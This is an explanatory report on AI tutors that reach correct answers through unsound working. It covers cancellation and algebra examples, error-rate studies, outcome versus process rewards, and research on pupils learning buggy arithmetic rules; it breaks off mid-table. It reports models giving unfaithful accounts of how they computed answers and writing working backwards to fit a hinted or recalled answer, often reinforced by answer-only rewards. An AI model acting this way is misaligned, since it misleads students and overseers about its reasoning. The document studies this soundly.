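# Risks of AI tutors whose correct answers rest on unreliable reasoning

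## What does it mean for a tutor to be right with unsound working?

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student learn a subject by setting problems, giving hints, marking attempts and explaining solutions. Such programs date back to the late 1960s, and for most of their history experts wrote every rule in them by hand. In the last few years developers have turned to large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a piece of writing, and can therefore produce an explanation of almost anything a student types in. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, note that a single written instruction is now enough to make a conversational tutor, and that systems like Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students. In a January 2026 press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from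 AI tutoring tools*, the UK government promised tutoring tools for schools by the end of 2027. The school, university, public body or company that makes a tutor available to students is its *deployer*.

A tutor's *final answer* is the result it gives for a problem, which anyone with an answer key can check. Its *working* is the steps and reasons it shows the student to support that answer. Working is *unsound* if at least one step is false, does not follow, or relies on a rule that is not generally valid. It is unsound whether or not the final answer is right.

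A correct answer with faulty working is good enough for a shopkeeper who asks for 15% off a £38 coat, because he only needs the price. A student who asks the same question needs the method, because she will have to use it on other numbers in the exam, without a tutor. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) reports that when older ChatGPT models acted as algebra tutors, 89% of sessions reached the right final answer but only 57% were free of errors.

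### Two solutions that end in the right place

Suppose a student asks a tutor to simplify 16/64, and the tutor strikes out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, leaving the correct answer, 1/4. Valid cancelling divides the top and bottom by a common factor, here 16. The tutor instead removed a digit that appears in both numbers, which no rule of arithmetic allows. If the student uses the same method on 12/24 and strikes out the twos, she gets 1/4 again, but the right answer is 1/2.

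Mathematicians call this *anomalous cancellation* and know exactly when it works. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, write the condition as an equation. If the top number has the digits a and b, and the bottom number has the digits b and c, then striking out the b gives the right result only when

(10a + b) × c = a × (10b + c).

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct because 16 × 4 is 64. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong because 12 × 4 is 48, not 24. Using the digits 1 to 9 and leaving out trivial cases such as 33/33, there are 720 fractions in which the second digit of the numerator matches the first digit of the denominator. Cancelling the matching digits gives the right answer for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A student who learns this rule from the solution for 16/64,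 which any answer key would mark as correct, has learned a rule that fails for more than 99% of these fractions.

An audience can also miss unsound working. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story about a lecturer who cancelled the sixes in front of a class of engineering students. Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half. This is only an anecdote, and some students may have noticed and kept quiet.

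The other example needs two mistakes. Expanding the bracket in 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 means multiplying everything inside it by −2.

| Correct working | Working with two mistakes |
|---|---|
| 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 | 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 |
| 5 − 2x + 6 = 1 | 5 − 2x − 6 = 1 |
| 11 − 2x = 1 | 11 − 2x = 1 |
| x = 5 | x = 5 |

In the right-hand column, the solver forgets that −2 times −3 is +6. On the next line, they combine 5 and −6 into 11 instead of −1. The second mistake happens to cancel the first, so the two columns agree from there on. Teachers recommend checking the answer by putting x = 5 back into the original equation, but this doesn't reveal the mistakes because it tests only the final answer.

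The tutor's answer is right only because its arithmetic mistake cancels out its faulty expansion. A student who copies the expansion but does the arithmetic correctly gets −1 − 2x = 1, and so x = −1, which is wrong.

Both examples are cases of *coincidental correctness*: a wrong rule or a pair of mistakes happens to give the right answer for the numbers in the problem. The worry for teachers is that the wrong rule will become a *misconception*, a wrong rule or idea that a student applies consistently. A right answer on the next problem does not rule this out. Koedinger's *Learning Science and Technology to Understand Your Domain and Improve Student Learning* describes a program called SimStudent, a simulated learner, that was given one solved equation, 3x = 9, so x = 3. It then solved 4x = 16 correctly, with x = 4. For 5x = 15 it wrongly gave x = 5, as though the rule were to copy the number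 in front of the x. The solved equation contained no mistake, and a program is weak evidence about children, but the sequence shows how a wrong rule can give a right answer on the first new problem.

### Kinds of unsound working

Language model researchers call a right answer with unsound working a "false positive", because a marker who checks only the answer will pass it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined such solutions by hand and sorted them into six types. The solutions came from a small model that had been rewarded in training only for right final answers. For a tutor, grouping the cases by what the student would learn from them is more useful.

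Sometimes a student learns an invalid rule that happened to work, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, an example Mang and colleagues use. The most common type in their sample is milder, a rule that holds only under a condition the solver never checked. If a problem asks for the positive solution of x² = 2x, dividing both sides by x gives 2, which is correct. If it asks for all the solutions, the same division misses x = 0. Nothing in the first solution shows a student that dividing by x requires x to be nonzero.

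Besides mistakes that cancel, as in the bracket example, a solution can contain mistakes that don't affect the answer because of what the question asks. A solver who finds x = −5 when the true value is 5 will still score full marks if the problem asks only for the absolute value of x. Mang and colleagues count such mistakes, whereas *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) allowed its human reviewers to disregard minor errors that left the answer unchanged. Disregarding them is reasonable when measuring how well a model solves problems, but it is a poor choice when judging a tutor, because the student's next problem may well ask for the sign.

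An unjustified jump leaves the student without any rule. Mang and colleagues call the extreme form a "miracle step". In their main example, the problem asks for every pair of functions satisfying a certain equation. The model tries two guesses, both of which fail, and then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. A student can copy that line into her notes, but she cannot use it on another equation, and if she tries to work out where it came from, she may well invent a false reason. A tutor who goes straight from 2x = 10 to x = 5 also skips a step, but this is not a jump in the same sense, because anyone studying brackets can fill it in. How much a tutor may skip depends on the reader, which makes jumps harder to mark than the other kinds of unsound working.

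Last, a tutor can attach a false general claim to a correct calculation. For example, it might work out that 3 × 4 = 12 and add that multiplying makes a number bigger. A student who believes this may then expect 4 × ½ to be more than 4, when it is 2. Checking the tutor's arithmetic with a calculator would not reveal the error. A tutor can also give a bad reason for a true general claim, such as declaring a pattern proved because it holds for n = 1, 2 and 3. Some patterns hold for much longer and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 1 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

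*Step-level checking*, which means judging each step of a solution and not only its final answer, can catch unsound working that answer keys miss. It has to cover the written explanations as well as the calculations.

Education researchers call a problem shown with its full solution a *worked example*. An *erroneous example* is a worked example containing a deliberate mistake, which the teacher usually tells students is there. A tutor's unsound working resembles an erroneous example, except that nobody planned the mistake or told the student about it. Whether unsound working does harm depends partly on *over-reliance*, which means accepting a source's output when it is wrong or without the checking it needs.

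### Explanations that are unfaithful but valid

Unsound working is a separate fault from an *unfaithful explanation*, which does not describe how the model reached its answer. The steps in an unfaithful explanation may still be valid.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides the clearest case. Researchers examined the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. They found calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, another determined its last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

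That reply is fine as a lesson, even though it is a false account of what happened inside the model. Six and nine make 15, so the student writes 5 and carries 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9, so the sum is 95. The same procedure works for any two whole numbers. The student needs steps that lead from the question to the answer by rules that hold elsewhere, and whether these steps do so doesn't depend on how the model got its answer. Similarly, a human teacher who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may still explain it as twice 7 × 4, and the pupil is no worse off. A model can also give a faithful account of a bad method, as it would if it really did cancel the sixes and said so.

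Faithfulness does matter indirectly, to anyone judging the working from the answer. If the answer comes from the steps on the page, a faulty step will usually make it wrong, so a right answer is some evidence that the steps are good. If the answer came from somewhere else, a right answer is much weaker evidence. Anthropic found that Claude, when given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead there. Steps made that way may or may not be valid, and a correct final answer doesn't show which.

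### How the two kinds of tutor produce their working

An *intelligent tutoring system* is an older kind of tutoring software that checks each student step against a model of the subject written by experts. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes an outer loop that selects the next problem and an inner loop that runs once for every step the student takes and can offer feedback or a hint. Koedinger and Aleven's *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2021) reports that one family of these systems, Cognitive Tutors, is widely used in American school mathematics. Their expert model is a set of if–then rules that can solve each problem in the various ways students do. For 3(2x − 5) = 9, in an example from Koedinger, one valid rule leads to 6x − 15 = 9 and another to 2x − 5 = 3, while a rule for a known misconception leads to 6x − 5 = 9. The program compares the student's step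 with the results of its rules. It accepts either valid line, and for 6x − 5 = 9 it shows a prewritten message that the 5 needs multiplying too. According to Corbett's *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (2002), the program flags any other wrong step in red without comment, and a student who asks for help gets up to three levels of advice, from the goal of the step down to how to carry it out. The working is therefore as sound as the rules and messages behind it. An expert can write a bad rule, but the rule stays the same each time it is used, and someone can find and fix it. Building these systems is laborious, and Corbett put the effort at just over 100 hours for each hour of classroom activity.

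A tutor built on a large language model has no such set of rules. Its developer writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model generates a reply to fit them. The instructions can be short. Gupta and colleagues used a few sentences asking the model to tutor the student on a problem, to nudge and ask questions, and not to give the answer away. They can also be very long. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university programming courses whose fixed instructions run to about 160,000 characters. It also looks up passages from the course's slides and textbook, sets a new limit at each turn on how much help to give, and has a second model check risky replies before the student sees them. Some developers also supply an answer key. In a separate test of problem-solving, Gupta and colleagues gave their models sample questions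 with answers, told them to reason in a scratchpad, and asked them to confirm that the result matched the answer provided. Many current models write out long reasoning like this before they reply, and tutors often hide it from the student. The model then generates the explanation that the student reads. There is no guarantee that this explanation agrees with the hidden reasoning, or that either one reflects the computation that produced the answer. An answer key can expose a wrong result, but it doesn't check the steps in between, and it also gives the model a hint, much like the one in Anthropic's experiment.

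## How often do AI tutors reach right answers by unsound steps, and why?

The most direct measurement comes from college algebra. Gupta and colleagues took problems from Apprentice Tutors, an older intelligent tutoring system, and ran two tests on five ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. In the first, each model solved 110 problems on its own, and the researchers graded only the final answers. The models averaged 85.5%, and the best, GPT-4o, reached 97.3%, while Apprentice Tutors gets all of them right.

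In the second test, people acted as students. They asked each model for help with the same 30 problems and followed its hints to the end, which produced 150 dialogues. Two reviewers read every dialogue separately and passed it only if they found no mistake in anything the tutor had written. The final answer was right in 88.6% of the dialogues (133), but the reviewers judged only 56.6% entirely correct (85, averaging their two counts).

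The paper doesn't report how many dialogues combined a right answer with a mistake, but the number must be at least 48, because 133 dialogues ended correctly and only 85 were free of errors. That is at least 32% of all dialogues and about 36% of those with a right answer. The same subtraction gives a minimum for each model.

| Model | Right final answers, out of 30 | Error-free dialogues (first reviewer, second reviewer) | Right answers with an error somewhere, at least (average) |
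|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27 | 14, 16 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 13, 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 21, 24 | 5.5 |
| o1-mini | 26 | 17, 13 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 27 | 22, 15 | 8.5 |
| All five | 133 | 87, 83 | 48 |

The reviewers agreed less than the paper suggests. It reports an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But one reviewer passed 22 of o1-preview's dialogues and the other passed 15. Across all five models, the counts imply at least 18 disagreements and a score of about 0.76 at most. It is hard to decide whether an explanation contains a mistake, even for people looking for one.

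They also rated each dialogue for clarity, feedback and other signs of good teaching, and about 90% did well. GPT-4 was among the best on this measure, at 93%, although it had the fewest right answers and, on average, the fewest error-free dialogues. A school that judged these tutors by their teaching manner would learn little about whether the content was correct.

The 36% figure overstates how often a right answer came with unsound working, because the reviewers counted every kind of error. In some dialogues the tutor rejected a student's correct answer or a correct intermediate step, for instance because the student had written √4 where it expected 2. Those are faults in a tutor, but the working it shows may still be valid. In their notes on recurring patterns, the reviewers mention only six cases of a right final answer with inaccurate steps before it. These notes were not a full count,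 so the true number is probably between 6 and 48, or between 5% and 36% of the right answers. OpenAI has since replaced all of the models.

### Marking the steps

Other researchers have had solutions to standard test problems marked line by line, which let them count faulty steps separately from other errors. These solutions aren't tutoring conversations.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) randomly selected solutions with right final answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model specialised in mathematics, and checked the steps by hand. They found a faulty step in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, 11.9% on MATH, a set of harder school problems, and 27.4% and 43.4% on two sets of olympiad problems.

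Part of this rise may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model solves 90% of some easy problems soundly and reaches the right answer by unsound steps on another 5%. Then about 5% of its right answers (5 of 95) are unsound. If it solves only 20% of some hard problems soundly, and again reaches the right answer by unsound steps on 5%, the unsound share rises to 20% (5 of 25) because there are fewer sound solutions. A school therefore needs to know how hard its problems are for the particular model behind the tutor. A pupil who studies 20 correct-looking solutions to word problems from a model like Zhang's would see about one with a faulty step.

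Right answers were less often backed by sound reasoning on competition problems, even with stronger models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions by two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 problems with a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning, and each solution went through three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those, just under half, had sound reasoning. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none with a valid argument.

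The largest gaps appear on IneqMath, a set of 200 olympiad-level problems about inequalities. For *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had medal-level competitors write new problems, which models were less likely to have seen. About half ask which sign belongs between two expressions, such as a + b and 2√(ab) for positive a and b. A model can try a = 1 and b = 4, which gives 5 and 4, then a = b = 1, which gives 2 and 2, and choose "greater than or equal to". The answer is correct, but two examples don't prove it for all positive numbers.

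One AI judge checked the final answer, and four others each checked the steps for one kind of fault. A solution counted as sound only if it passed all five checks. Grok 3 mini had the most right answers of the 29 models, 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions were sound. OpenAI's o3 got 37.0% of answers right, and 21.0% of its solutions were sound. Letting o3 write more raised its share of sound solutions to about 31%, where it levelled off, while o1's share stayed at 8% regardless of the length allowed.

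IneqMath is a severe test because it counts missing justifications as errors, including some that a teacher might let pass. Its judges are language models, which agreed well with human markers overall. On average, they found a gap in the logic in 85% of a model's solutions, a generalisation from a few examples in 60%, and a miscalculation in only 7%. The last figure is the least reliable, because the judge that looked for miscalculations was the weakest and matched the human markers on only 71% of solutions. But even a perfect check of the arithmetic would have missed the gaps in the logic.

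Models have improved a lot since these tests. Leading models now prove major theorems, some of which had been famous open problems for decades, and computers have checked some of the proofs line by line. It would be wrong to apply Gupta's 36% or Guo's half to a tutor that runs on one of today's best models and teaches school algebra.

But a model that can write a sound proof won't necessarily do so in every reply, and a tutor's chat messages don't normally go through a proof checker. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded ordinary written proofs of university-level problems by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models nearly always passed on problems with a standard method, such as separating the variables in a differential equation. On other problems, they often wrote what looked like a rigorous proof but got the exact logical implications wrong, which the study calls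 "hallucinated rigor". Newer models have since overtaken these five as well.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tests whether newer models notice bad reasoning in solutions they are marking. The models almost never gave full marks when both the answer and the reasoning were wrong. When only the reasoning was invalid, Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and the older o1 to 74.8%. These figures don't measure how often the models make such mistakes themselves, but they suggest that a right answer makes a model less likely to notice a fault. This matters if a developer relies on the model to check its own draft before a student sees it.

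### Where unsound working is still likely

A company pays for every reply its tutor generates, so it has a reason to use a smaller model than the best one available. Mang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini on 32 competition questions that the researchers' own small model had answered correctly at least once, but never by sound steps. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with unsound working. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with unsound working. The researchers picked questions that invite lucky answers, so both rates are higher than a student would normally meet. But the difference between the two models is large, so a deployer who reads about a leading model's achievements should check whether the product uses that model.

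A long conversation gives a tutor more chances to go wrong than a single solution does. If each reply has a 98% chance of being sound, independently of the rest, the chance that all 20 replies in a session are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Real mistakes are not independent, because a tutor may build on an early mistake for the rest of the session, or the student may point it out in the next message.

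Diagrams add another source of error because the tutor has to interpret them before it can reason about them. For example, a triangle might have two sides marked equal and a 60° angle between them. A tutor that overlooks the marks and assumes the triangle is equilateral because it looks that way will correctly give the other two angles as 60°. But if the angle between the equal sides is 40°, the other two are 70°, and a student who has learned to trust the look of a drawing will get them wrong. The studies above don't measure how often this happens. IneqMath contains only written problems, and Mang and colleagues discarded a question whose answer depended on a diagram.

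### A law tutor with an answer guide

In algebra, a wrong final answer is at least a sign that the working may contain a mistake. In law or history, the reasons make up most of the answer, and there is often no short result to check against an answer key.

Alimardani and Jane (2025), in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, tested a tutor of this kind in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Their chatbot, SmartTest, ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They wrote its questions and a guide to the right answers, hid both from the students, and instructed it to encourage students to think rather than simply give them the solution. They sometimes revised these instructions more than 20 times before a class. Volunteers used SmartTest for up to ten minutes at a time, in five rounds during late 2023, and their human tutors went through the correct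 answers afterwards.

The first three rounds used short crime scenarios. In one, a character takes someone else's bicycle, and the student had to argue whether the facts supported each element of larceny, a form of theft. SmartTest made at least one error in 39.5% to 53.5% of these conversations, depending on the round. The rate fell to 26.9% in the fourth round, which used short questions, and to 6.3% in the fifth, where the expected answers were only a few words long. Over all five rounds, 64 of 178 conversations contained an error.

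Alimardani and Jane counted incorrect information, confusing feedback and any failure to correct a student properly, such as saying "That's correct!" after a partial answer and then supplying the full one. Most of their published examples are of this sort, so the rates describe how reliably SmartTest responded to students, not how often its working was unsound. They also made the judgements themselves, on a small number of conversations.

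Some of the examples come close to a right answer with a bad reason. One question was whether schizophrenia had influenced a defendant's behaviour during an attack. A student said yes, reasoning that the illness was ongoing and so must have been present at the time. An illness can be present without influencing an act, so the reason doesn't support the answer. SmartTest called the answer absolutely correct, then described the influence, which the student had never mentioned. A student who stopped reading after the praise would have kept the faulty argument.

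Another error began with a gap in the guide. In this course, the rules on joint criminal enterprise, under which people who agree to commit a crime can share liability for it, come from past court decisions, not a statute. The authors had forgotten to include this in the guide. When SmartTest asked for the relevant law and a student named the Crimes Act, it called this "a good start" and added that the Act would most likely contain relevant laws. A human tutor in the subject would have known the answer was wrong without the guide.

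In the best round, both errors depended on the order in which students gave their answers. The question called for two aims of sentencing, "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". A student who began with "deterrence" got a correction or a request to try again. Two students began with "rehabilitation", heard that another aim was involved, and then said "deterrence". SmartTest congratulated them, although "deterrence" was just as incomplete as when a student gave it first. The authors had tested many possible replies in advance but not that sequence.

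Alimardani and Jane later replayed five conversations in which the original model had done badly, using six newer models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran each conversation three times per model and scored the replies out of five. GPT-4o did best, scoring 2 points higher than the old model on average, while o1-mini scored 0.7 points lower. The same model sometimes gave very different replies to the same conversation, and o3-mini's scores on one conversation differed by 3.5 points. Five conversations are far too few to rank the models, which are all now out of date. But because replies can vary this much, a teacher who tries a question once and gets a good reply can't assume that the next student will get one too.

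### Training that rewards the final answer

Much of a model's skill in mathematics comes from *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The easiest way to score an attempt is to compare its final answer with an answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this an *outcome reward*.

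A model in training might simplify 16/64 by striking out the sixes and writing 1/4. In another attempt, it might divide the top and bottom by 4 to get 4/16, divide by 4 again, and miscopy the result as 1/5. An outcome reward gives the first attempt full credit and the second none. Training then makes the first attempt more likely, including its invalid step, and the second less likely, even though its divisions were valid.

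Training would soon eliminate this rule, because striking out digits gives the wrong answer for nearly every other fraction. Habits that usually give the right answer are harder to remove. A model may generalise from a few cases, or assume without argument that the largest triangle is the equilateral one, and on competition problems it will often be rewarded because the answer is right. This could help explain why generalising from examples was so common in the IneqMath solutions. A miscalculation, by contrast, usually makes the final answer wrong, so the model gets no reward.

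Guo and colleagues blame outcome rewards for the unsound solutions they found. Their evidence can't establish this, because developers had trained both of their models with such rewards and they had no differently trained model for comparison. They also describe how the fault could spread to new models, which developers often train on solutions written by existing ones. Keeping every solution with a right answer would leave unsound solutions in the training data.

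Mang and colleagues trained a small model twice from the same starting point, changing only the reward. The first run used outcome rewards. In the second, another model read each whole solution and scored it from 0 to 10 against a list of things that a sound solution to that problem must contain. A reward that depends on the steps is called a *process reward*.

With the new reward, miracle steps in the test solutions fell from 175 to 50, and cases where the model applied a rule without checking its conditions fell from 232 to 113. The researchers also gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The share of problems with at least one right and sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is good evidence that the reward itself makes a difference, but it comes from small models, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both wrote the lists and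 judged the results. The researchers compared its judgements with those of human markers and found no sign that it favoured their method.

One type of mistake, the kind that did not affect the final answer, increased from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to the longer, more detailed solutions that the new reward encouraged. They consider it a minor side effect, but it is more serious in a tutor.

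Process rewards require someone or something to judge the steps, and hiring experts to do it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues examined a popular shortcut, in which a model completes a solution eight times from a given step and the step is labeled correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. The label therefore still depends on the final answer. If a solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, every attempt to continue from that step will arrive at 1/4, so the invalid step will be labeled correct.

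Zhang and colleagues trained one checking model on 860,000 solutions labelled by this shortcut and another on about 264,000 labelled by people. They then tested how well each model found the first faulty step in flawed solutions and passed solutions with no faulty steps. The model trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, while the other, despite its larger training set, scored 40.1. Most of the publicly available checkers they tested found the fault in fewer than half of the solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step, and their own best checker found it in 58%. A developer who uses such a checker to reward sound steps will therefore still reward many unsound ones.

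### Working written to fit a known answer

A model can sometimes produce the right answer before working through the problem. Mang and colleagues tested this by making their small model give a final answer with no steps and collecting its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Depending on the problem set, the right answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of the problems. Guessing can't account for this, since in one of the sets every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 64 blind guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

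Miracle steps were especially common where the answer was available in this way. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems that had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound working. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably seen many of the questions with their answers in its original training text. It could then recall answers it could not derive, so a failing argument would jump suddenly to the right answer. They note that this is a correlation, and that some of the problems may simply have been easy to estimate.

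Outcome rewards strengthen the habit because a recalled answer receives the same reward as a derived one. Earlier research reviewed by Mang and colleagues found the same tendency outside mathematics contests. A model biased towards an answer may justify it with a plausible explanation that contradicts the facts. The reader then gets an explanation that is both unfaithful and unsound, and can't detect either fault from the confident final answer.

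A deployer can create the same conditions by giving a tutor an answer key without worked solutions. Suppose the key lists x = 5 for the bracket problem, 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1, and the tutor makes a sign error when it expands the bracket. Correct arithmetic from there leads to x = −1, which doesn't match the key. The tutor could go back and find the sign error, but it could also make a second mistake that produces x = 5, much as Claude worked backwards from the hint in Anthropic's experiment.

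## What do students learn from a solution that contains a mistake?

Reading a good solution is one of the best ways for a beginner to learn a procedure. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (John Sweller and Graham Cooper, 1985) reports five experiments on how people learn to rearrange equations. In four of them, some students solved equations unaided, while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar equation. The students with worked examples finished the material faster. They then solved similar equations more quickly and with fewer errors, but had no advantage on equations with a different structure. *Effect of Worked Examples and Cognitive Tutor Training on Constructing Equations* (Reed, Corbett and colleagues, 2013) calls this a seminal study, and researchers have since found the same *worked-example effect*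 in many other subjects.

The usual explanation is that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has little room. A beginner making x the subject of a formula must remember the goal, compare it with the current line and try out possible moves, which leaves little capacity for noticing why the successful move worked. With a worked example, the student doesn't have to search for the right move. Students who already know the method need worked examples less, and Likourezos and Kalyuga describe an *expertise-reversal effect*, in which students come to learn more from solving problems as their knowledge grows. So worked examples help beginners most, but beginners are also the least able to tell whether a step is valid.

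How much a student learns from an example also depends on how she studies it. In *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), eight college students studied chapters of a physics textbook, thought aloud while reading worked examples in mechanics, and then solved problems. The students who did well had explained the examples to themselves. They worked out when each step applied and how it followed from the principles in the text, and they noticed when they had not understood something. The weaker students explained much less, judged their own understanding inaccurately, and relied heavily on the examples when solving the problems.

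Eight students is a small sample, and the better students may simply have explained more. A student who explains an example to herself also ends up with more information, which might be what helps, rather than the act of explaining. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* examined this possibility. Its preliminary results suggested otherwise, because ready-made explanations worked less well than those the students produced themselves.

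All these examples were correct. Explaining a faulty one to herself could help or hurt a student. If she asks when she may strike out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, she might try the same thing on 12/24 and discover that it fails. Or she might conclude from the example that she can strike out any digit that appears on both the top and the bottom, in which case explaining it has led her to a false general rule.

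### How pupils build wrong rules from examples

In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) found that children doing arithmetic follow procedures remarkably well but often follow the wrong ones, whereas teachers often put wrong answers down to carelessness. The paper calls a small, consistent fault in a procedure a *bug*, a word borrowed from programmers. One pupil in the study answered five addition problems like this.

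| Sum | Pupil's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 41 + 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 328 + 917 | 1345 | 1245 |
| 989 + 52 | 1141 | 1041 |
| 66 + 887 | 1053 | 953 |
| 216 + 13 | 229 | 229 |

The pupil carries, but never sets the carried amount back to zero. In 328 + 917, the ones make 15, so he writes 5 and carries 1. He correctly adds the 1 to the tens, making 4, but then adds it to the hundreds too, making 13 instead of 12. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who counts the carry on his fingers might forget to fold them back. The bug has no effect when there is only one column to carry into, so this pupil would get every sum of two two-digit numbers right.

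To find out how common such bugs are, Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, analysed about 20,000 answers from 1,300 schoolchildren who had taken a 15-question subtraction test. According to Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, on more than 20% of the papers every answer was exactly what a single bug would produce, and roughly another 20% fitted a bug closely. One group of 107 children missed all six questions that required borrowing from a zero. The original marking had recorded only that they scored 60%, so a teacher could not tell from it that they lacked one specific piece of the procedure.

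In *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, VanLehn (1985) attributed the bugs to the way pupils learn arithmetic, arguing that they mostly generalise from examples. On this account, the teacher's explanation helps mainly by showing them which features of the examples to generalise.

In 65 − 19, a pupil can't take 9 from 5, so she borrows from the 6, turning it into a 5, and gets 46. The 6 is the right digit to borrow from because it is the next one to the left, but it is also the leftmost digit in the number. The textbooks that VanLehn examined introduced borrowing with two-digit numbers only, so their first examples fitted both descriptions. Some pupils learned to borrow from the leftmost digit, so in 365 − 109 they borrowed from the 3 and got 166, instead of borrowing from the 6 and getting 256. Only six of the 375 pupils with systematic errors made this one, though a researcher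 had described it in 1926.

Those pupils saw only sound examples, and some still learned a false rule. A tutor could do more harm by teaching the false rule outright. For example, it could solve 65 − 19 by telling the pupil to borrow from the leftmost digit, and its answer, 46, would still be correct.

VanLehn's theory doesn't account for every bug. When he derived its predictions formally, they included 25 of the 76 bugs that researchers had observed in subtraction, or 33%. Under a looser test, where a bug only has to be describable by features visible in examples, the figure rises to 85%, but he admits that the reasoning behind this estimate is weak. Some bugs seem to have other origins, such as confusing subtraction with addition.

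Talia Ben-Zeev tested the idea in an experiment reported in *The Nature and Origin of Rational Errors in Arithmetic Thinking* (1995). She taught participants an invented number system, NewAbacus, so that none of them would have habits from school. Each participant then saw an example of only one part of the method for adding in it. On unfamiliar kinds of addition, they made systematic errors that depended on which example they had seen. This is better evidence than the pattern of bugs in schools because Ben-Zeev controlled what people saw. However, her examples were incomplete and contained no false steps.

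Pupils sometimes improvise a wrong answer rather than follow a fixed rule. A pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero will get stuck on 305 − 109, because she can't take 1 from the 0 in the tens column. If she skips that step, she gets 206. If she takes the 1 from the 3 but leaves the zero as it is, she gets 106. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that some pupils switch between such improvisations within a single test, while others make the same mistake when tested again two days or six months later. In one study, 49% of American third-graders had a stable bug in subtraction, compared with 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders.

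VanLehn's explanation for the stable bugs is that the pupil learned from her own mistaken solution, as she would from a correct one in a textbook. He also conjectured that when a pupil gets stuck and is shown the next few actions, she turns them into a new piece of procedure and attaches it at the point where she was stuck. He thought it probably mattered little whether the help came from a teacher, a friend's paper or a textbook. He called most of this speculation and had not yet simulated it. If he is right, an AI tutor gives its hints just when a pupil is most likely to build them into her method, whether or not they are sound.

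### Benny and the answer key

A pupil can hold wrong rules for years even when every answer is checked. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old who had used the programme Individually Prescribed Instruction since second grade. Pupils worked alone through graded exercises and took tests, and an aide marked the work against a key. Pupils needed 80% to move on. Benny had completed more units than nearly anyone in his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

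When Erlwanger talked to him, he found that Benny had a rule for everything and that many of the rules were wrong.

| Problem | Benny's rule | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 | Multiply the digits, then count the decimal places in the problem | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | Add the digits, then count the decimal places in the problem | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 3/10 + 4/10 | Add the tops and keep the bottom | 7/10 | 7/10 |
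| 2/1 + 1/2 | Add the tops and add the bottoms | 3/3, or 1 | 2½ |
| 5/10 as a decimal | Add the top and bottom, then place the point | 1.5 | 0.5 |

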